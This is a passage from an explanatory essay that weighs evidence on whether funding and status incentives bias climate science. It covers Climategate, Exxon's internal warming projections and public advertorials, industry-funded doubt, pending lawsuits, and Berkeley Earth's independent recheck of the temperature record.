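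All of this concerns hurricane research, one of the more uncertain parts of climate science. Weinkle says her study doesn't assess how strong the evidence on hurricanes is.

### What the leaked emails show

In November 2009, someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which helps compile one of the main global temperature records, and put them online. Critics named the affair "Climategate" and still cite it. Bradley (2026) wrote in *Romantic Science to a Climate Alarmist* that the emails exposed a bias that continues today.

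The most famous email is from 1999. Phil Jones, then the unit's joint director, told colleagues he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". "Mike" was Michael Mann, and the decline was in temperatures estimated from some tree rings in the far north. These rings track temperature well until about 1960, then wrongly suggest cooling while thermometers show warming. Jones was preparing a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report and replaced the misleading part of the tree-ring data with thermometer readings.

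Researchers had already discussed this mismatch in journals, so Jones wasn't hiding a secret. But people who saw only the graph couldn't know that the tree rings didn't show recent warming and so might also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages. The email is a fair reason to be less sure how unusual today's temperatures are, but not to doubt the thermometer readings.

The emails about journals are more relevant to gatekeeping. In 2003 Mann suggested that colleagues stop sending papers to the journal *Climate Research* after it published a sceptical study co-written by Willie Soon. In 2004 Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers, one of them by McKitrick and Michaels, out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". In 2008 Jones asked Mann to delete emails about the IPCC's work, while outsiders were requesting such correspondence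 under freedom of information law.

Jones clearly wanted to exclude work he thought was bad, but the IPCC's 2007 report discussed both papers. McKitrick says it dismissed his without good grounds. The case of *Climate Research* is harder to judge, because a boycott can be an attempt to silence dissent or a response to poor standards, and the people involved may not be sure which. The journal's incoming chief editor, Hans von Storch, also thought the study should not have passed peer review, and he and several other editors resigned over it.

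The university asked Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, to lead an inquiry. In July 2010 his panel concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt and that they had not corrupted peer review or the IPCC's work. It criticised them for failing to be open and called the 1999 graph misleading. In less than two days, the panel also built its own temperature record from public data and got much the same result as the unit's. Other inquiries in Britain and the United States found no fabricated data either. Britain's information regulator said the university had mishandled requests for information, but by then it was too late to prosecute anyone.

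Critics such as Michaels rejected the inquiry's findings, pointing out that the university had commissioned and paid for it and that the panel never asked Jones directly whether he had deleted emails. These complaints are reasonable, but even on the worst reading, the emails show a few influential scientists trying to keep out work they despised. They seem to have acted more out of loyalty and irritation than for money, and they couldn't stop others from publishing and citing that work.

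### A paper written for *Nature*

Scientists can also bias published results by writing papers to suit editors' preferences, even if editors reject nothing. In a September 2023 essay in The Free Press, "I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published", the climate scientist Patrick Brown said he had done this. A week earlier, *Nature* had published his team's finding that warming had raised the risk of very fast wildfire growth in California by about 25% on average.

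Brown stood by the number, but he said he had looked only at warming and had not tried to measure other influences, such as forest management and the people who start most fires, because a fuller paper would have been harder to publish. The Patriot Post's *Climate Narrative Trumps Science* reports that he thought leading journals wanted papers to say that the effects of climate change were pervasive and catastrophic, and that practical adaptation was not the main answer.

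Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal had no preferred narrative and that Brown's conduct reflected "poor research practices". She noted that the referees had asked about factors other than climate and that Brown's team had argued against including them. Steven Davis, one of Brown's co-authors, was surprised by the essay. He said researchers often keep a narrow focus to make a study manageable, and that he had not meant to mislead anyone.

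The referees' questions count against Brown's account, because on this occasion the journal's own process pushed towards a fuller paper. He never sent *Nature* the fuller version, so nobody knows whether the journal would have rejected it. In the same week, *Nature* also published a non-catastrophic result, that marine heatwaves had little lasting effect on fish that live near the sea floor.

Still, Brown's description fits two of the measurements above. In leading journals, Harlos and colleagues found larger effects, and Weinkle and colleagues found more positive results. All three concern the effects of warming, not its cause. A preference for striking results at a few journals could also have a large effect on the public. Of the 50 climate papers that got the most attention online over five years, 32 came from *Nature*, *Science* and their sister journals, according to *The Social Feedback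 Loops That Constrain Climate Science*, from the Breakthrough Institute, where Brown now works.

Brown and two psychologists later told The College Fix that journals' preferences also affect which studies people attempt. Curry (2019) similarly argues that the IPCC's focus on dangerous human interference with the climate has led scientists to neglect natural variability. A funnel plot can't detect this kind of bias because it can only reveal missing results on questions that people have studied. But neglecting a topic is a weaker charge than hiding results, because someone who thinks natural variability matters more can study it, as Curry has.

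### Which way the errors lean

If scientists benefit from raising alarm, their mistakes should mostly exaggerate the problem. Michaels (2008), in *Evidence for "Publication Bias" concerning Global Warming in Science and Nature*, looked for this pattern in the two best-known journals. He argued that if existing forecasts are unbiased, a new finding should be as likely to improve the outlook as to worsen it. He reviewed 116 papers, by Reckova and Irsova's count, and found that the overwhelming majority worsened it. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, gives the ratio as 15 to 1 and says he blamed federal funding for the imbalance.

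The principle isn't quite right, because an unbiased forecast should not change on average but may still change more often in one direction. If there is a 90% chance that the next study will raise a forecast by 0.1 °C and a 10% chance that it will lower it by 0.9 °C, the expected change is zero, even though nine studies in ten would raise the forecast. This probably can't account for a ratio of 15 to 1. The bigger problem is that Michaels assumed the existing forecasts were unbiased. If they had been too mild, honest new findings would also have been mostly worse.

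The sociologist William Freudenburg also concluded, from similar evidence, that constant attacks had made the IPCC too cautious, so its estimates should be expected to understate the problem, as Skeptical Science explains. Freudenburg (2010) reported that new findings in US newspapers were more than 20 times as likely to suggest that climate change would be worse than expected as to suggest the opposite. His sample is flawed because newspapers favor bad news, but he partly addressed this by including a period when the same papers had tended to exaggerate challenges to the consensus.

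One way to choose between Michaels and Freudenburg is to check whether the central estimate of climate sensitivity rose. It should have risen if dozens of studies had correctly shown that the planet was more sensitive than scientists believed, but it was the same in 2021 as in 1979. This isn't decisive, because many of the papers were about particular effects, such as melting ice. But it suggests that *Nature* and *Science* can print a lot of alarming papers without changing the scientific consensus much.

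For some of those effects, the old estimates were too mild. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and lose credibility if they raise false alarms. One of their examples was sea level, which rose by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, when the IPCC's 2001 report had led people to expect less than 2 mm. Arctic sea ice in September shrank by almost 8% a decade from 1953 to 2006, about three times as fast as in the average climate model.

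Brysse and her colleagues chose their examples, and a critic could choose others. Fourteen years is a short time to judge sea level, and the loss of September sea ice slowed after the record low of 2012. Still, their explanation shows that scientists can gain status through caution as well as alarm, which weakens the assumption that incentives in climate science all push in the same direction.

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts contains the best-known exaggeration, the claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article about one scientist's opinion. At least one glacier expert had warned before publication that the date was wrong, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. More recent studies project that the region will lose between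 a third and two thirds of its ice by 2100, depending on emissions.

A single mistake is little evidence of which way errors lean in general, so the review the Dutch government ordered afterwards is more useful. Its environmental assessment agency checked 32 summary conclusions about regional impacts from the same IPCC report. It found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, but it noted that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects. The authors had meant to warn governments about the biggest risks, which is defensible, but readers who took the summaries for a balanced forecast would have been misled.

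Heavy reliance on RCP8.5, a scenario with very high coal use, has probably led to more exaggeration than any single mistake. Weinkle testified to the US Senate that common estimates of the economic risk from climate change rely on highly implausible scenarios. She blamed linked interests among researchers, campaigners and the financial industry, where dramatic reports can influence investment. She may be right that some firms benefit from frightening numbers, but convenience for modellers probably also explains much of the scenario's popularity.

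The same projection can contain both exaggeration and understatement. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 cm by the end of the century. The top of that range assumed emissions about as high as those in RCP8.5, which now looks much too pessimistic. But the range left out any future speeding up of the ice flowing off Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC didn't think it could estimate. In 2021, for a similar scenario but with better estimates of the ice, the IPCC put the likely rise at 63 to 101 cm.

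## What Exxon's own scientists projected

Governments have wanted different answers about the climate at different times, but an oil company's interest has been steadier, because people who accept that burning oil warms the planet may decide to burn less of it. If incentives determined what scientists conclude, Exxon's scientists should have found that carbon dioxide causes little warming.

Exxon stood to gain if the public doubted global warming, but it also needed accurate forecasts for its managers, who were planning projects that would run for decades. Its private research could therefore conflict with its advertising, as it did for many years.

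### What the industry's scientists told it

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's management committee that most scientists thought people were most likely to change the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Two years later Exxon put instruments on one of its supertankers to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. Lamont-Doherty, Columbia University's earth science laboratory, worked with Exxon on the project. In the early 1980s Exxon ended the project and turned to computer models.

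In a 1980 communications plan, Exxon explained that it was doing the research because governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels. The company wanted to understand the science and speak about it with some authority. Geoffrey Supran, a historian of science, quoted the plan in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who managed some of this work, wrote that Exxon's results were "in accord with the scientific consensus" and that the company had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish them. Cohen therefore accepted the consensus while Exxon was paying him. He changed his mind much later and publicly criticized the consensus after he retired.

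The wider industry had heard about the problem earlier. *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) lists early contacts between scientists and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas trade association. The API paid for research on carbon dioxide at the California Institute of Technology in 1955. The physicist Edward Teller warned the API about global warming in person in 1959, and the API commissioned studies from the Stanford Research Institute in 1968 and 1969. Shell wrote a confidential report on the greenhouse effect in 1988.

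Most of these warnings repeated outside scientists' findings, and in the 1950s and 1960s those scientists were far from certain. Exxon spokesman Alan Jeffers said it was "not a credible thesis" that the company had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists did, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*. He was right, but Exxon's more careful critics claim only that the company knew as much as scientists elsewhere.

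### Sixteen projections and two tests

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked that claim in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999.) Twelve of these, written between 1977 and 2003, forecast both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide or other forcing behind them. Some included high and low scenarios as well as a central one, so there were 16 projections in all.

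The 16 projections by Exxon's scientists averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for 18 academic and government projections from the same era.

The internal documents came from collections that journalists, campaigners and ExxonMobil had put online, not from a full search of the company's files. Journalists might have passed over a dull memo that predicted little warming. But ExxonMobil would have had good reason to publish such a memo in its defence, and the collection it released contains none.

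Supran and colleagues tested each projection in two ways. The first was to compare the projected rate of warming with the measured rate, in most cases from the year of publication to 2019. This comparison tests both understanding of the climate and the ability to predict fuel use. Someone who understands the climate perfectly will still get the temperature wrong if they misjudge how much coal and oil people will burn.

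The other test corrects for this by comparing the warming with the radiative forcing that caused it. When a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the researchers estimated the forcing in watts per square metre as

Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*′ / *C*)

where *C* is the concentration at the start and *C*′ is the concentration later. They then calculated the "implied transient climate response", which scales the warming to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

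iTCR = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the warming and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. The iTCR is normally lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans warm slowly, so some of the eventual warming hasn't happened yet.

For both tests, the researchers gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no change. For a single rate of warming or a single iTCR, it works out as

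skill = 1 − |projected − observed| / observed

A perfect forecast scores 100%, a forecast of no change scores zero, and a forecast that is too high by more than the observed change scores below zero.

### Working through the 1982 projection

Exxon's best-known projection is a graph in an internal briefing from 1982, marked as proprietary. In that graph, 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide brings 1.3 °C more warming than 450 parts per million. The forcing between those two levels is

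5.35 × ln(600 / 450) = 1.54 watts per square metre

so the iTCR is

3.7 × 1.3 / 1.54 = 3.1 °C

Supran and colleagues gave the projection a skill score of 37% on this test, which implies that the observed figure was about 1.9 °C. Exxon's forecasters had greatly overestimated how strongly the climate would respond.

The projection did far better on the rate of warming, with a score of 82%. A rough calculation helps explain why. Carbon dioxide rose from about 341 parts per million in 1982 to about 411 in 2019, a forcing of 1.0 watt per square metre. With an iTCR of 3.1 °C, that forcing would produce 0.84 °C of warming in 37 years, or 0.23 °C per decade. The actual rate was about 0.19 °C per decade.

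The Exxon graph often held up as an uncannily accurate forecast was partly lucky, because two mistakes partly cancelled out. Exxon's forecasters seem to have assumed that the oceans would not delay the warming, which made their figure too high. But they counted only carbon dioxide and left out methane and other gases that were also warming the planet, which made it too low.

### How well the projections did

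Exxon's 16 projections had an average skill score of 67% for the rate of warming, and the 12 from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72%. The academic and government projections averaged 69%. On the iTCR test, Exxon's averages were 67% for all 16 projections and 75% for the 12.

The researchers also tested whether each projection was statistically consistent with what happened, meaning that the difference could plausibly be zero. For the rate of warming, ten of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent. Because scenarios on the same graph aren't really separate forecasts, they also counted each graph or table only once, and by that count ten of 12 (83%) were consistent. On the iTCR test, 75% were consistent by either count.

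These percentages are less informative than the skill scores, because a projection with a wide uncertainty range passes more easily. The 1982 projection, one of only three without a stated range, narrowly failed on the rate of warming despite its skill score of 82%. Only five projections scored higher, so at least five of the ten that passed scored lower.

The earliest projection, which Black presented in 1977, was the least accurate. It showed more than twice the warming that occurred and scored −22%, so a forecast of no warming would have been closer. On the iTCR test it scored −49%. Black had taken the projection from other scientists' work, so the error came more from the early literature than from Exxon's modelling.

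Some other low scores came from bad guesses about emissions. A 1985 projection for a high-emissions scenario scored only 28% on the rate of warming but 92% on the iTCR test. The scientists had understood how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but the scenario assumed too much of it.

A forecast of no change was also easy to beat by the later years. Anyone in 2003 could have done it by extending the trend of the previous two decades in a straight line. The projections from 1982 and 1985 are more impressive because the warming trend was much less obvious then.

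The company's scientists also estimated when people would be able to distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. Ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985 gave dates with a median of 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC first made that distinction in 1995, at the early end of that range. At the time of their estimates, Exxon's scientists agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but they didn't yet think anyone could show that it had.

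### Did Exxon confirm the science independently?

People often describe Exxon's research as a separate confirmation of the mainstream view. But the 16 projections came from far fewer than 16 sources. The averages below come from the scores that Supran and colleagues published:

| Where the projections came from | Number | Average skill, rate of warming | Average skill, iTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other scientists' work, which Exxon's scientists reported | 4 | 51% | 43% |
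| Exxon's planners, 1982 | 1 | 82% | 37% |
| A model developed with academic co-authors, 1985 | 7 | 66% | 81% |
| A later model developed with academic co-authors, 1994–2003 | 4 | 80% | 74% |

One of the four projections from other scientists is the IPCC's, from its 2001 report. Eleven projections came from two models that Exxon's scientists developed with academics, including Martin Hoffert of New York University. Seven results came from the same model, so they aren't seven separate tests of it. The 1985 paper that scored highest appeared in a volume published by the US Department of Energy.

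Supran and colleagues believe Exxon's scientists produced the remaining projection, from 1982, on their own, but its crucial number was probably borrowed. Its iTCR of 3.1 °C is almost the same as the 3 °C that Charney's panel gave in 1979 as its central estimate of climate sensitivity, so a planner who looked up that figure would have got nearly the same graph.

All of Exxon's projections came from energy balance models, which treat the Earth as a simple budget of heat coming in and going out. Scientists usually choose the climate sensitivity they enter into such a model. They can then use the model to project how fast the warming will arrive, but not to confirm that the sensitivity is right.

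So Exxon did not independently confirm the science. If academics had made a basic error about climate sensitivity, Exxon's scientists would probably have repeated it.

Their work is much better evidence about incentives. They could choose the climate sensitivity, which gave them an easy way to please an employer who disliked the answer. They could have used 1.5 °C, the bottom of the Charney panel's range, and roughly halved the eventual warming they projected without contradicting the panel. Instead, they chose figures that led to much the same projections as other scientists'.

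A critic could object that nobody at Exxon wanted a low warming projection in the early 1980s, when climate policy was a distant prospect and managers mainly wanted to know what to expect. This is a good objection to relying on the early memos, but a weaker one to relying on the papers from 1994 to 2003. By then the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, was publicly dismissing climate models, and its scientists were still publishing projections of substantial warming.

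A critic could also answer that Exxon's scientists wanted the respect of their academic co-authors. The projections count against the idea that scientists reach the conclusions their funders want, but they can't rule out the idea that status alone produced the consensus.

### What Exxon told the public

In their original study of the company's communications, published in 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents: internal memos, scientific papers, other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials" (paid advertisements written in the style of opinion articles). They recorded whether each one acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and human-caused. To be fair to older documents, they did not count doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether warming was real, or up to 1995 about the human role.

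Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents (16 of 20) acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. The percentage for internal documents is less precise because there were so few of them.

Exxon's scientists were less sure that the effects would be serious. Of the 17 internal documents that took a position on this, six acknowledged serious effects and eight both acknowledged and doubted them.

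Executives expressed doubts about the cause as well. In 2000 Raymond wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. In an advertorial that year, the company called climate models "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate". In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that the models weren't good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million would differ from those of 450. On Exxon's 1982 graph, that difference was 1.3 °C. Tillerson could fairly have called the figure uncertain, but his company's scientists had published useful projections for 30 years.

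A 1988 internal memo suggests that this was deliberate. It proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions about the greenhouse effect. The advertorials changed after 2004. Most of those that took a position then acknowledged the problem, but nearly always by discussing how to cut emissions rather than stating what causes warming. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that the company relied heavily on the word "risk" and on the word "demand" to describe consumers' energy use.

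Exxon's scientists published dozens of papers, so none of this means the company hid its research. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), Supran and Oreskes called that accusation a "straw man" and said they had never made it. They complain that a handful of specialists read the papers, while millions of people could read the advertisements.

### Exxon's objections

In 2020, Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, published a comment arguing that the 2017 study had "at least two methodological flaws", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*.

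One objection was that the study compared Exxon's research with Mobil's advertisements, although the companies did not merge until 1999. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, reported an industry group's count that 25 of the 36 advertorials were older than the merger. This objection is serious because if one company's scientists accept global warming and another company's advertisers doubt it, neither company has contradicted itself.

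Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that they had always identified the company behind each advertorial, and that Mobil knew about the science too. A 1983 Mobil report warned that doubling carbon dioxide could cause 1.7 to 3.3 °C of warming, though it noted considerable uncertainty. It added that public alarm might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s, Mobil's foundation gave Lamont-Doherty $25,000 a year for climate modelling, partly so that Mobil's scientists could get to know leading experts.

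They give a better answer in the addendum, where they looked at the merged company alone. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position on the cause of climate change expressed doubt. Sixteen is a small number, but in those years the same company published the research and placed the advertisements.

Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3% of the advertorials and that the campaign group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" them. To check this, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and screened 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with the climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged that humans were causing it. The original figures of 81% and 12% were somewhat too harsh on the company, as one would expect if Greenpeace had favoured the worst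 examples. The contrast with the scientific papers was still very large.

Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in analysing texts, whom Exxon had paid. She objected that Supran and Oreskes had rated the documents themselves instead of using people who didn't know the study's purpose. The two were "as non-blind as could be imagined", she wrote, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. She also pointed to a 2015 tweet, two years before the study, in which Oreskes declared that Exxon had misled the public, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

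This is the strongest criticism of the method. The two researchers agreed on 89% of the overall ratings in a sample, but people who share an opinion can agree and both be biased. In their reply, they called Neuendorf an example of "experts for hire" and didn't address her point about blind rating.

This kind of bias probably couldn't explain the whole gap. Many of the advertorials are blunt, and anyone can check the ratings against them. According to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup did not challenge their reading of any of the 187 documents.

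### The researchers' own interests

Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has prominently criticized Exxon, helped pay for the 2017 study and supported Supran's work on the projections. Both researchers have briefed lawyers who are suing oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. Oreskes was once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against ExxonMobil. They disclosed all of this in the 2023 paper and said the firm had no part in the research.

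These are conflicts of interest by the standards that critics apply to industry studies. They should worry readers more about the communications study, which depends on judging what a text means, than about the analysis of the projections. In that analysis, the researchers followed a method that other scientists had used on academic models, and they put their data and code online. They also reported the 1977 failure and the 1982 projection's poor score on the iTCR test, neither of which helps a case against Exxon.

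Some conclusions in "Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" go further than its numbers support. It says Exxon predicted warming "correctly and skillfully", which fairly describes the average but leaves out the wide spread around it. It also says Exxon's models "independently corroborated" other scientists' findings, which is hard to reconcile with 11 of the 12 having academic co-authors.

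### Paying for doubt

Oil companies also paid other people to question the science. From 1989 to 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, fought limits on emissions. In 1995 a Mobil scientist, Leonard Bernstein, drafted a primer on climate science for the group. He wrote that the basis for a human effect on the climate was well established and "cannot be denied", and that the sceptics' theories offered no convincing argument against it. The group decided to leave out the section on those theories.

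In 1998 a team assembled by API, including an Exxon lobbyist, drafted a plan to change public opinion. The plan defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science, and it proposed recruiting and training scientists who were new to the debate. *The New York Times* obtained the plan, and industry representatives said it was only a proposal. Carrying it out would have combined selective sharing with something close to industrial selection.

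The best-known recipient of industry money is Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who thinks the sun explains much of the recent warming. Documents released in 2015 showed that he had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade, and that at least 11 of his papers since 2008 hadn't disclosed the funding. In correspondence with funders, he called his papers "deliverables". Soon said that money had never influenced his research. The Smithsonian took part of the money as overhead, as universities do with government grants.

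In 2005 Soon published a paper, funded by ExxonMobil, API and a Koch family foundation, arguing that carbon dioxide was unlikely to be the main cause of Arctic warming. At the same time, ExxonMobil employed Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist whose papers took the warming effect of carbon dioxide for granted. The simplest explanation for these opposite conclusions is that each scientist believed what he wrote, and that the company found both useful because Kheshgi's work informed it and gave it credibility while Soon's helped keep the argument going.

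### New documents and unfinished lawsuits

More documents came out in 2026 through a Massachusetts lawsuit that accuses ExxonMobil of deceiving consumers and investors. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported that the state's court filings include previously undisclosed papers on the company's internal deliberations. One of them, from 1992, is about how melting Arctic ice could affect the business, according to *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the company. This fits the earlier evidence that people inside Exxon took warming seriously.

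The article focuses more on another document, the sworn testimony of Joseph Weissman, who worked on Exxon's project to make fuel from algae. He called the claims in a company press release about the project "patently false". His testimony may matter to the lawsuit, but it concerns Exxon's honesty about algae and has no bearing on the cause of global warming.

Courts haven't settled whether Exxon deceived the public. In 2019 a New York judge ruled on a narrower question, clearing the company of misleading investors about how it accounted for the costs of climate regulation. On 2 November 2026 an Oregon judge allowed Multnomah County's claims of fraud and public nuisance against Exxon and other companies to go ahead (Multnomah County, 2026). Such a ruling normally decides only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to win.

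The US Supreme Court could stop many such cases. On 5 October it heard a request from ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor to block a lawsuit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. The decision may determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). After the hearing, Ford thought the outcome was open (2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*). The justices are considering whether federal law leaves room for these claims under state law, not what the companies knew.

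In the main ruling on Shell, in November 2024, a Dutch appeals court threw out an order for the company to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The court found that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but declined to set a percentage. Shell had argued about who should decide how fast to cut emissions, and did not dispute that emissions warm the planet.

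## Rechecks by sceptics and forecasts against measurements

Exxon's scientists would probably have shared any basic mistake that academics made. People who suspect such a mistake can check for it more directly by working out the Earth's temperature themselves, or by comparing old forecasts with the temperatures that followed.

### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had often criticised climate research. Muller (2012) wrote in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* that by 2009 he had found problems in earlier studies that made him doubt whether the world was warming at all. Other groups had used fewer than 20% of the available weather stations, many stations were poorly located, and cities had grown up around some of them. He also worried about the human judgement involved in correcting the data.

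In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to redo the analysis. Its biggest private donor at first was the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which gave $150,000. Koch is an oil billionaire who has funded campaigns against limits on fossil fuels. The federal laboratory where Muller also worked gave $188,587, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley scientists' climate data review puts them at center of national debate*. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* also lists a climate research fund that Bill Gates created.

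Some climate scientists distrusted the project before it had published anything. Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research suspected "an agenda", and Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked why a scientist would accept Koch's money. They judged the project by its funder, as people who attribute the climate consensus to funding do with government-funded research.

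The older groups had used at most about 8,000 stations, because their methods needed long records. Muller's team combined 14 databases and used about 40,000, as Physics Today's *Earth's land surface temperature trends* (2013) explains. When a station moves or gets a new thermometer, its readings can jump for reasons unrelated to the climate. Other groups estimate the size of the jump from neighbouring stations and adjust for it. Berkeley Earth instead cut the record in two at the jump and treated the pieces as separate stations, which gave it about 170,000 fragments. Its program then treated each monthly reading as a sum:

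reading = global land average + effect of latitude and height + station's own offset + local weather

The program repeatedly adjusted the averages and offsets until the part left over for local weather was as small as possible. Suppose a station averages 12 °C in a valley, then moves up a hill and averages 10 °C. Without a correction, the move would look like two degrees of cooling. The program removes this drop by giving each fragment its own offset, so only the changes within each fragment affect the trend.

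The team announced its first results in October 2011. Land temperatures had risen by 0.90 ± 0.05 °C between the 1950s and the 2000s, the figure that Rohde, Muller and colleagues (2012) later published in *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature*. This was close to what NASA, NOAA and a British group had found. Using only rural stations or separating good stations from bad ones made little difference. Muller said, "I think I'm surprised that the results agree with previous groups," in Scientific American's *Skeptical Research Effort Confirms Global Warming, Again*.

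In July 2012 the team extended the record back to 1753 and found about 1.5 °C of warming over land. Temperatures dipped after big volcanic eruptions and otherwise rose in line with carbon dioxide, with no sign of the sun's cycles. Muller concluded that humans were "almost entirely the cause", a stronger claim than the IPCC had made. He still thought many claims about the effects of climate change were exaggerated or wrong, including those that blamed it for Hurricane Katrina and polar bear deaths. According to the Charles Koch Foundation (2017), he said "Not at all" when asked on television whether the foundation was upset.

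### How much Muller's conversion is worth

Muller was less of a sceptic than the word "conversion" suggests. In 2003 he wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history. In March 2011, before the results came out, he called global warming "a serious problem" and told the *Los Angeles Times* not to expect "any huge surprises". He doubted the data more than the physics. But he designed the study around the sceptics' complaints and accepted money from a donor who would probably have welcomed a different answer.

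Anthony Watts's response is better evidence of how sceptics reacted. Watts, who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That?, had said he would accept whatever the team found, then refused to, according to SourceWatch's *Berkeley Earth Project*, a page on a wiki hostile to sceptics. He reasonably objected that the team had publicised its papers before peer review. McKitrick, who refereed one of them for the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, had recommended major revisions, as Ashley Thorne reports in *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*. The main paper eventually appeared in the first issue of a little-known journal, so its peer review is weak evidence of its quality. The team also put its data and code online, which is more useful because critics can rerun the analysis.

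Curry co-authored the first four papers but declined to work on the one about the cause of warming. She called its analysis "way oversimplistic", according to Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change*. I think she was largely right, because many things have risen since 1750 and two rising curves can match without one causing the other. Muller tried several alternatives, including world population, and found that carbon dioxide fitted best, but he accepted that this didn't prove causation.

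The size of the warming is more informative than the shape of the curve. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 40% since 1750, which is about 0.49 of a doubling (log₂ 1.4). Land warming of 1.5 °C is therefore about 3.1 °C per doubling, roughly what the physics predicts. But this supports the physics only modestly, because land warms faster than the sea and other gases also contributed to the warming.

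Berkeley Earth's result on the warming itself is much stronger. The team showed that NASA and NOAA hadn't created the warming by choosing stations or adjusting data. But it started from many of the same thermometer readings as everyone else, so it couldn't show that the thermometers were right.

### Badly placed thermometers

Watts had recruited volunteers to inspect US weather stations, and they found many next to car parks, buildings and air-conditioning vents. According to Muller, Curry and colleagues in *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in the United States*, the survey put 70% of the stations in the two worst classes, where errors could exceed 2 °C or even 5 °C. By comparison, the estimated warming from 1956 to 2005 was only about 0.64 °C.

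A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high still measures the right amount of warming. A badly placed station distorts the trend only if its siting gets better or worse over time, for example when someone builds a car park next to it.

In 2011 a team led by Souleymane Fall, which included both Watts and Christy, tested whether this had happened. Poorly sited stations showed too much warming in their daily minimum temperatures and too little in their maximums. These errors were about the same size, so average temperatures rose at nearly the same rate at good and bad stations. Watts was right about the problems with the stations, but his survey helped show that those problems hadn't created the US warming trend.

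In July 2012, on the day Muller's article appeared, Watts released a new analysis that reached the opposite conclusion. The analysis didn't correct for changes in the time of day when observers read their thermometers, a problem that one of his co-authors, Steve McIntyre, soon acknowledged. NOAA has built a separate network of carefully sited US stations away from cities. Since 2005, its readings have closely matched the adjusted readings from the older network.

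Using uncorrected data, Spencer attributes about 60% of the warming at urban and suburban US stations since the late 1800s to growing population density. But he found that this effect largely disappeared after about 1960, so it can't explain the rapid warming since then. The United States also covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface.

### The sceptics' satellite record

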